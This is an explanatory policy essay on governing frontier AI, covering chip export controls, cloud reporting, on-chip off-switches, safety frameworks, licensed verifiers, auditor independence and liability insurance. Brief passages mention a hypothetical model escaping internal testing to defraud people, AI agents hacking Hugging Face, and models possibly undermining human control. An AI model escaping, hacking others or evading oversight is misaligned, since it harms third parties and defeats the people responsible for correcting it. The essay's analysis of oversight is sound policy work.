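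Foster co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of checking for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose a security mechanism, and could choose between location checks, periodic audits and other options. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner could move smuggled chips before a periodic audit, and argues that inspections should be random or come with very short notice. The department would also be limited to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Software location checks would probably qualify, but stronger tamper-resistant hardware would not.

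Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that Congress might include three chip measures in its annual defence bill. One is the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict more chipmaking machines. According to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. On 5 December, McGuire still expected Congress to pass three such measures by the end of the year.

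A location check would have missed some of what worried the senators, because a company in Beijing can rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays in Malaysia, where it is registered.

### Reporting by cloud providers

Cloud providers bill for computing, so they keep records of which chips each customer used, for how many hours, and how much power and network capacity the work took. Researchers have used data like this to train software that recognises AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the data came from customers who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software against deliberate concealment.

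Biden's executive order required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. The requirement lapsed with the order, but it showed that the government could run such a system. The rule of November 2026 is narrower and works through export law. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it uses advanced American chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Its operator has to trace layers of ownership to find out who the customers are.

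Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. At 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, these chips would perform just under 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a 10^26 FLOP training run would take them more than ten years. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use while keeping any one customer well below frontier scale.

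Because a provider might spread the work over several buildings, the Bureau counts "linked data centers" together if they share work as a unified whole. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. Data centres that already serve customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The rule gives regulators no information about a large training run by a customer from any other country. Even a general reporting duty would miss developers that own their data centres, and a single provider cannot recognise a run that a customer has split across several providers. Kryś and colleagues say providers would have to share information to detect such runs, and think that work on customer checks and monitoring is moving too slowly. But the usage records they would share can reveal a company's plans and may fall under European privacy law.

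### Inspection of data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a registry. This needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as deployable today. But visits take a lot of labour and reveal little about what the chips computed before the visit.

Power data can help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Utilities already meter large sites, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared one. This works much better for the largest training runs than for small ones. BLOOM, an older open model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, less than a six-hundredth of the 100 megawatts that a frontier run needs. Power use also looks similar for AI training and other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study has measured how often this would cause false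 alarms.

The most demanding inspections would combine short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and destructive tests of sample chips to catch owners who actively deceive inspectors. The researchers who proposed this level of scrutiny consider it not yet feasible. It would matter most for a treaty between rival states, while a domestic regulator with the power to demand documents could manage with less.

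### Controls built into the chip

Chips could also record or restrict their own use. None of the controls in the table below exists yet in a form that would resist a determined owner. The ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Control | Purpose | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counter | Check how much computing a training run used | Needs research and development |
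| Workload attestation | Prove a fact about a run without revealing the model | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Slow or stop a chip if an authority does not renew its licence | Needs research and development |
| Limits on connections between chips | Stop buyers from combining chips into a large cluster | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties | Start a large run only when all of them have signed | Speculative |

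Some of the features needed to track computing already exist. The H100 has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's internal software. The H100 can also produce a signed report about the software it is running, but this feature did not yet work across many chips at once, and frontier training uses thousands.

One off-switch design would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each would need about 40,000 transistors, so together they would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. A block would allow a fixed amount of computing and then stop working until it received a new licence. A milder version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that the transistor count is probably too low, because it leaves little room for defences against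 physical attack.

How strong those defences must be depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will mostly look for software flaws, which existing techniques can address. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. The taxonomy therefore recommends chips that show evidence of tampering for an inspector to find later, instead of chips that nobody can break. Sabotage at the factory is more dangerous because it could affect every chip in a production run.

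The largest drawback is the time required. In the taxonomy's estimates, development takes 18 months to four years, and it takes another four years before enough chips have the controls. If work had begun in April 2026, the controls would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own chips, and training may depend less on large clusters.

### Distributed training

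Companies spread a training run over several data centres mainly because they struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Google trained Gemini 1.5 this way and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, so frontier developers were already using distributed training by early 2025. Neither company has said how far apart its data centres were.

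Splitting a training run across sites weakens any rule that looks only at individual buildings, but most chip controls still work. The operator needs as many chips as before and has to buy or rent them. Export controls still limit the total, and a registry can add up the chips one company owns at different sites. Inspectors have more places to visit, though each is likely to be large. A regulator can also order the operator to stop, because one company controls the whole run. Limits on connections between chips have lost the most effectiveness, since newer training methods need far less communication.

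### Decentralised training

Decentralised runs have been much further from the frontier. The largest models that Kryś and colleagues found in mid-2025 had about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than others of that size. Training such a model on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND, or about 1/1,700 of 10^26. The startups behind these projects had raised about $145 million and hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. They have had more than a year since then to train larger models.

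Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware. Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had 280,000 graphics chips at its peak and passed 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take just over three years, though AI training would probably be much slower because the computers would have to exchange more data.

Better methods could also close the gap by reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount falls tenfold a year, which was Epoch AI's best guess, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 6 × 10^22 in just over three years. Small projects may benefit less from those improvements than large companies do, but they might also skip most of the work by starting from a powerful open-weight model and adding reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections better than pretraining does. The early results are discouraging. INTELLECT-2, which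 contributors trained this way, seems to have become slightly worse than the model it started from, though decentralisation may not have been the cause.

| Instrument | Distributed training | Decentralised training |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Effective, because the run needs as many chips | Partly effective, because contributors may use consumer chips |
| Registry and location checks | Effective if they add up each owner's chips | Weak, because no one owns the cluster |
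| Cloud reporting | Effective if providers share reports | Partly effective, for contributors who rent chips |
| Power data and inspection | Effective, but with more sites to visit | Mostly ineffective |
| Order to stop training | Effective, because one operator is in charge | Ineffective if no one is in charge |

Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls should focus more on memory speed and connections inside a server, which still matter when links between sites are slow. They also expect large companies to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any method the volunteers invent and use it on far more chips. A regulator therefore has some time, but no chip control in the table would reliably stop a decentralised run that had become dangerous. People would then have to rely on defences against what the model could do.

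### Surveillance and concentrated power

Many critics think controlling computing would be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would mean total control over the world's networks and computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

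Others worry about what would happen if the controls worked. A corrupt government could use a chip registry to find and punish its opponents, a risk that Sastry and colleagues acknowledged when they argued for chip controls. Established AI companies could lobby for licence rules that keep out competitors and academic researchers. Countries that import their chips would depend on the few that make them, and a remote off-switch would let a foreign government shut down their hospitals' computers as well as their AI laboratories. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work with the consent of the states they visit and cannot turn off a reactor from abroad.

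Chip companies would gain power too. Export controls already depend on sellers to identify their customers, and McGuire sees the Megaspeed affair as a warning about leaving enforcement to private firms. A company that also controlled an off-switch could disable a competitor's machines or come under pressure from its own government to do so.

Supporters of compute governance respond that they want to monitor very few computers. Frontier training uses a tiny share of the world's chips, and a limit equal to 760 H100s does not affect laptops. This is a good answer to Mueller as long as dangerous models need enormous training runs, but it gets weaker as those models need less computing, because a regulator who wants to keep covering them has to lower the threshold and monitor more people. The taxonomy cites research which found that a threshold low enough to stop the misuse of small AI systems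 would disrupt many legitimate academic and business projects.

Privacy-preserving checks can reduce the intrusion. A cloud provider can count a customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total nears the legal limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Secure hardware may eventually let a developer prove that a run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. But every exemption makes privacy harder to preserve. To decide whether a customer qualifies for the November rule's exemption for recommender systems, somebody has to find out what the customer is using the chips for.

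Legal limits can deal with some of the remaining risk. A law could restrict a registry to data-centre chips, forbid its use for other investigations, set a date for deleting records and let owners appeal to a court. Designers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use a remote off-switch, but nobody has worked out the details.

These protections are strong enough to justify counting large clusters and identifying the companies that rent them, which requires less personal information than banks already collect. They do not yet justify an off-switch controlled by one government, because new leaders could use it against the people it was meant to protect. Extending chip controls to consumer hardware would be even harder to justify. If dangerous models become cheap enough to train on ordinary computers, testing what models can do and strengthening the systems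 they might attack would protect people better than monitoring every machine.

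## Deciding who writes and checks the safety rules

Chip counts and cloud records can show that a company is training a very large model, but not whether the model is safe. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, turn that decision into rules and check that developers follow them. Private governance offers four ways to do this, and each leaves the developer less free to judge itself.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What the check can show |
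|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own framework | The company | The company | Whatever the company chooses to report |
| Joint industry commitments | Several companies, often with a government | Usually nobody | Little, unless members publish evidence |
| Outside compliance audit | The company | An auditor | Whether the company kept its own rules |
| Licensed IVO | A government sets the goal and the IVO works out the tests | The IVO | Whether the rules and safeguards are good enough |

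### Safety frameworks and joint commitments

Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how a complete one would work:

1. The company identifies the dangers its models could pose and looks for ones nobody has listed yet.
2. It states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm.
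3. For each danger it picks a measurable warning sign, such as a score on a test of biological knowledge, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. Once a model reaches the warning sign, the safeguards have to meet the standard.
4. If they don't, the company pauses development or release until they do.
5. It names the people who make these decisions and the people who check them.

A developer knows its own systems better than any outsider and can revise its safety framework in weeks, without waiting for a legislature. But it can also revise the framework because a rule has become inconvenient. California's law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fines also give companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

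Joint commitments address a different worry, that a careful company will lose ground to a careless one. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of flaws, to protect unreleased model weights and to report what their models can do. But a promise that suits sixteen companies tends to be vague, and these came with no penalties and no one to monitor them.

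### Compliance and adequacy

Outside auditors can do two different jobs. In a compliance audit, they check whether a company did what it promised in its framework. In an adequacy assessment, they judge whether the company would be safe enough if it kept every promise.

Suppose that a framework requires filters to block 90% of requests for help with biological weapons once a model passes a certain test score. A compliance auditor confirms that the company ran the test, reads the score and measures the filters. If they block 90%, the company passes. An adequacy assessor would point out that attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

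1 − 0.9^n

If a company's filters block 90% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one request through. Filters that blocked 99.9% would reduce this to 1%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and the company can close their accounts. Even so, the company could pass every compliance audit and still offer little protection.

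Compliance audits are easier because the company has already supplied the standard, but they work badly when that standard is loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and an auditor cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. A company with a strict framework can also fail an audit that a company with a weak one would pass.

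An adequacy assessor needs a standard set by someone else. The frameworks rarely provide one, since all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If the assessor invents the standard, a private firm decides how much danger the public should accept. The proposal for licensed IVOs is largely an attempt to solve this problem.

### The argument for regulatory markets

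In the 2026 version of their proposal, Hadfield and Clark start from the premise that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. The EU's AI Act and the main American risk guidelines tell companies to identify and reduce risks, but neither specifies how to measure a risk or how much of it is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark also discuss China, a partial counterexample. A Chinese standards committee requires chatbots to refuse at least 95% of one set of test questions and at most 5% of another. A state can evidently write precise rules quickly, but nobody knows how these will affect the systems' quality and cost.

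Hadfield and Clark's second premise is that industry has no democratic authority to fill the gap. Governments usually leave technical details to standards organisations, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. That worked for riverboat steam boilers in the 1830s because everybody agreed that the goal was to prevent explosions. But people disagree about what makes a hiring system fair, and Hadfield and Clark think engineers have no authority to settle such questions for everyone else. Existing standards also give little guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a business to set objectives such as fairness but lets the business decide what they mean in practice.

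They conclude that a market of licensed private regulators would supply both the skill and the authority. An elected government sets the goal, which gives it democratic backing, and competition for clients improves the regulators' methods. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark apply this to biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. It would then appoint an expert group to license companies whose methods give high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make dangerous toxins, even when skilled attackers try to bypass its safeguards. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and tighten the requirement as they learned more. Different countries could license the same testing company while setting different goals, so a developer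 would not need a separate regulator for each market.

A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars and take away the licence of a regulator whose clients crash too often, but it cannot wait for biological attacks before acting against a regulator. The expert group in this example therefore has to judge the tests themselves, which takes much of the technical skill that governments supposedly lack. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the state would still need its own experts, but they expect its task to be easier because it could oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

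That saving disappears at the frontier, where Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms, so a government would have about as many regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark also warn that competition may fail in a market with only two or three developers, because each regulator needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing them. If each regulator needed at least three clients, eight developers could support two regulators. The better argument for regulatory markets at the frontier is that they would pay for new testing methods even with few competitors.

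The market for such services is still small. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at a February 2026 workshop described weak demand from industry and hesitant investors. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes IVOs, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems. The panellists also criticised current tests for typically using a handful of prompts, since some failures appear only after hundreds of exchanges. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises an earlier workshop, where 33 experts recommended pilot projects to refine the licensing and testing before governments rely on them.

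### Ball's voluntary version

Ball takes the idea of competing private regulators from Hadfield and Clark but changes who has to join and who sets the standard.

| Question | Hadfield and Clark's market | Ball's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Does a developer have to join? | Yes | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government sets outcomes | The private body writes the standard, though lawmakers could add targets later |
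| What does the government assess? | Whether the regulator achieves the outcomes | Whether the body is competent, independent and diligent |
| Why would a developer cooperate? | The law requires it | It gains protection from lawsuits over misuse by customers |

In Ball's scheme, a commission of officials and outside appointees licenses the private bodies, and each body audits its clients once a year. The protection from lawsuits does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also does not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. Ball would also accept weaker protection. For example, it could end once an incident caused more than $500 million in damage, or a court could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

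Ball defends the protection by comparing AI to the telephone. Nobody can sue a phone company over a fraudster's calls, and a company that had to pay for every misuse of a general-purpose technology could not stay in business. The comparison works well for ordinary fraud but less well for a model that gives a novice the expertise to make a pathogen, because the developer can test for that ability and a phone company has no similar test. If the protection applied only up to a set level of damage, lawsuits would remain available for the worst cases.

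The scheme also lets the commission revoke the licence of a private body that ignores violations. Every developer that body certified then immediately loses its protection from lawsuits, so developers have a reason to avoid bodies with a reputation for carelessness. But if one body certified most of the leading developers, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits over one developer's misconduct. Giving the innocent developers a few months to find another certifier would make the threat of revocation more believable, but it would also weaken their incentive to choose carefully.

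Ball's version gives the public less say over the level of risk. The commission would judge applicants' technical ability but have no broad power to make rules, so the private bodies would make most of the value choices that Hadfield and Clark want to leave to elected governments. But Ball's scheme could start sooner, because nobody would have to agree on national safety targets first.

### How well developers have kept their promises

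Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence from the companies up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of them scoring zero.

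A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. A company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret, and some signatories build few models of their own. The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, since a company could score well for work it would have done anyway. Still, the public could not tell whether the first companies to sign had kept their promises more than a year later, which is a basic flaw in the arrangement.

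Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate what companies promised and don't measure whether they kept those promises. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the researchers and his colleagues. Companies might reasonably object that a young industry cannot match the practices of the nuclear industry.

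The study's results are a good answer to that objection. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance (who decides and who checks), where the best practices combined would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies could fix much of this without a scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, however, even the best practices combined would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

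For the most recent ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. No company scored above a C− on preparing for the loss of control over advanced AI.

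These grades depend more on opinion than the percentages in the other two studies do, because each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The institute does not publish individual grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the companies did not answer the survey. One of them, Mistral, told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls.

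The graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached specified dangers, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This finding depends less on the graders' opinions, because anyone can compare old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could lower standards across the industry. If every company may relax its rules once a rival has done so, one company's decision to relax its rules can allow all the others to follow.

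The index also found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. An outside compliance audit would not help much with either problem, because leaders who overrule the safety staff are still complying with the company's rules if those rules allow it.

### Anthropic's delay

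A company can also restrain itself more than its published rules require. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects.

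Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities across the field by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is plausible because rival companies kept training and Anthropic continued its smaller experiments.

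The estimate measures only time. Better protection against theft and anything the reassigned staff discover could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay. But nobody outside Anthropic decided how long the delay should last or what the company had to achieve before resuming.

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research on improving later models. He suggested that the industry should wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and the 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days. The delays add up because every new model is subject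 to the wait, but research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Some critics want far more. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require an international agreement, because the slowdown would have to last many years, longer than America's lead over China. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. When Anthropic slowed down temporarily earlier in the year, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a narrower criticism, telling Fortune (2026) that the frontier needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not one-off decisions by individual companies. Both criticisms raise the practical problem of how competitors could slow down together.

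### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models, a court could treat this as rivals limiting what customers can buy, and the agreement might be illegal even if their aim was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that the ban was illegal.

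Ball warns that frontier developers could break antitrust law by sharing safety research directly, although sharing would spare them from duplicating expensive work on tests and safeguards. While the law can obstruct useful agreements of this kind, it also protects the public from some harmful ones, such as a joint safety standard that keeps out competitors by demanding something only the largest companies can afford.

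A company can avoid the problem by slowing down without any agreement, as Anthropic did. For sharing information, Ball proposes an intermediary, either the government or a private governance body, that would collect each developer's results and pass on what the others need to know. Its remit would have to stay narrow, because passing messages about release dates through an intermediary would not make an illegal agreement legal.

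Legislation is the safest way to arrange a joint slowdown, because developers that obey the same legal limit have not made an agreement with one another. A legislature could also explicitly exempt specified kinds of safety cooperation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

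A legal slowdown would still need proof that everyone had slowed. Anthropic made this a condition in June, when it suggested a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company wanted to slow down. Verifiable limits would make its motives matter less, because competitors could rely on evidence instead of trust.

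### Developers who stay outside

Voluntary rules bind only the companies that join, and those companies can leave. The companies that most need checking may also be the least likely to volunteer. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published full safety frameworks by June 2026, so a compliance auditor would have nothing to audit at those companies.

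Ball replies that joining should bring rewards. Besides legal protection, certified developers would gain a reputation that helps them sell to cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals. Fathom's workshop added insurance cover as a possible reward. These rewards should attract wealthy companies with many American customers. They offer little to a developer whom American courts cannot easily reach, or to a startup that would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a catastrophe.

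Hadfield and Clark avoid the problem within a country by requiring developers to buy oversight. This is the better choice for the largest developers, because there are few of them, they can afford it, and one that stayed out could cause harm too great for any lawsuit to repair. A voluntary scheme makes more sense for smaller developers, and a government could use one to find out which private regulators do good work before it requires anyone to hire them.

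A government can compel a foreign AI company to follow its rules only by controlling access to its market. It can bar the company from selling an AI service until a licensed regulator has approved it, and a company that wants the customers will probably comply. A developer that gives its weights away has no sales to lose, so this threat doesn't work on it. Hadfield and Clark concede that as powerful open-weight models spread, governments will struggle to impose rules on bad actors and will need other tools.

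## Keeping the checkers independent

An outside checker protects the public only if it will report bad news about its own client. In most proposals for IVOs, the developer chooses the checker, pays it and can hire a different one next year. That is enough to cause capture, even without bribery or knowingly false reports. If developers prefer lenient checkers, those checkers will take business from strict ones.

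### When honesty pays

Suppose a verifier finds a serious weakness in a developer's safeguards and can write either a strict report or a lenient one. Let F be the client's fee, s the chance that a strict report loses the client, q the chance that somebody later exposes a lenient report, and V the value the verifier would then lose, such as its other clients or its licence. A strict report costs the verifier s × F on average and a lenient one costs q × V, so honesty pays if:

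q × V > s × F

Suppose a verifier's fee is $10 million, a strict report has a 40% chance of losing the client, and a lenient one has a 5% chance of being exposed. The strict report then costs the verifier $4 million on average, so honesty pays only if exposure would cost it more than $80 million. If a third party assigns verifiers to developers, the chance of losing the client might fall to 5%, and the threshold would drop to $10 million.

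| Arrangement | s | q | V must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks the verifier | 0.4 | 0.05 | $80 million |
| Third party assigns the verifier | 0.05 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| Developer picks, and a public body rechecks many reports | 0.4 | 0.5 | $8 million |
| Third party assigns, and a public body rechecks many reports | 0.05 | 0.5 | $1 million |

F should include all the income the client might bring in, including consulting contracts. A developer that usually stays for five years is worth $50 million, which raises the first figure in the table to $400 million. With so few frontier developers, losing one could cost a verifier a large part of its income.

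For AI, q is probably very low. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If experts cannot agree on what a strict report would have found, nobody can prove that a verifier was lenient. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish evidence instead of asking the public to trust their judgement.

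The condition covers only financial incentives. Many AI evaluators chose their job because they worry about AI, and some would write the strict report even if it lost them money. Friendship with a developer's staff can also make an evaluator more lenient, even when no fee is at stake.

### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) compares IVOs with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The banks that issued the securities chose which agency to hire and paid for the rating, so an agency that graded strictly could lose the business to a rival. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

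Conflicts of interest don't explain all of this, because the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. The evidence about the effect of competition is better. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied corporate bonds as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch was stronger, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

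*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) gives a formal explanation. In its model, an agency weighs the fee for an inflated rating against the reputation it will lose if the security fails, which is close to the condition above. Adding a second agency can make the market less efficient, because issuers can ask both for a rating and buy only the more favourable one. Inflated ratings are also more likely during booms and when more investors accept ratings at face value.

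Frontier AI has both of those problems, since money is pouring into the industry and few customers can judge a technical safety report. Hadfield and Clark count on competition to improve private regulators' methods. The record of the rating agencies suggests that competition could instead make reports more lenient if developers can shop around for a verifier. A law could make such shopping harder by requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached and every draft assessment they received.

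Assigning verifiers would be more effective, but a law requiring it may be hard to pass. In 2010 the U.S. Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities. The final law replaced the board with a study, and issuers still choose their own rating agencies.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial of a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose 233 of them at random for four changes:

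1. The plants no longer chose their auditors, who instead received their assignments at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the trial happened to use more honest auditors.

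Random assignment and central payment reduced s in the condition, while the repeat measurements raised q. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A regime that copied only the central fund might benefit much less.

The lesson about incentives should carry over to AI because it depends on who hires the auditor, not on what the auditor measures. Rechecking will be harder, because a second technician can repeat a chimney reading within weeks but no instrument measures the chance that a model will deceive its developer. Still, a second team can rerun a test of biological knowledge, attack the same filters again or check whether the company followed its own release procedure. A regulator could recheck a random sample of such findings and rely on published reasoning for the rest.

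Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down, which is probably why honest reports led to cleaner air. It had hundreds of plants and many auditors to assign to them, whereas there are fewer than ten American frontier developers and perhaps three or four capable verifiers, so random assignment would make little difference. A public body could instead rotate the verifiers every few years and forbid developers from rejecting one without giving a reason.

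### Making the checker pay for mistakes

Weil would keep private verification but put insurers in charge of it. Every frontier developer would have to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm the developer does to others. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers have enough capital to pay claims. The insurer would set the premium after examining the developer with its own specialists or a hired evaluator. It could require the developer to fix a weakness as a condition of coverage. Policies would last a year and cover the whole company. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a fresh assessment.

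Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories, the private American certifier whose mark appears on billions of products. Weil thinks its history supports insurance instead. Fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because electricity was new and they had to pay for fire damage. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, but Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they demand a safe one. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who don't buy it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the hack did not depend on Hugging Face being OpenAI's customer.

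His other main case is car insurance. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance for harm they cause to others. Insurers want accurate safety ratings because they pay the claims, and they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

Insurance changes the checker's incentives because an insurer bears the expected cost of its own leniency, even if nobody exposes it. If overlooking a weakness raises the chance of a $500 million claim by two percentage points, the mistake costs the insurer $10 million on average.

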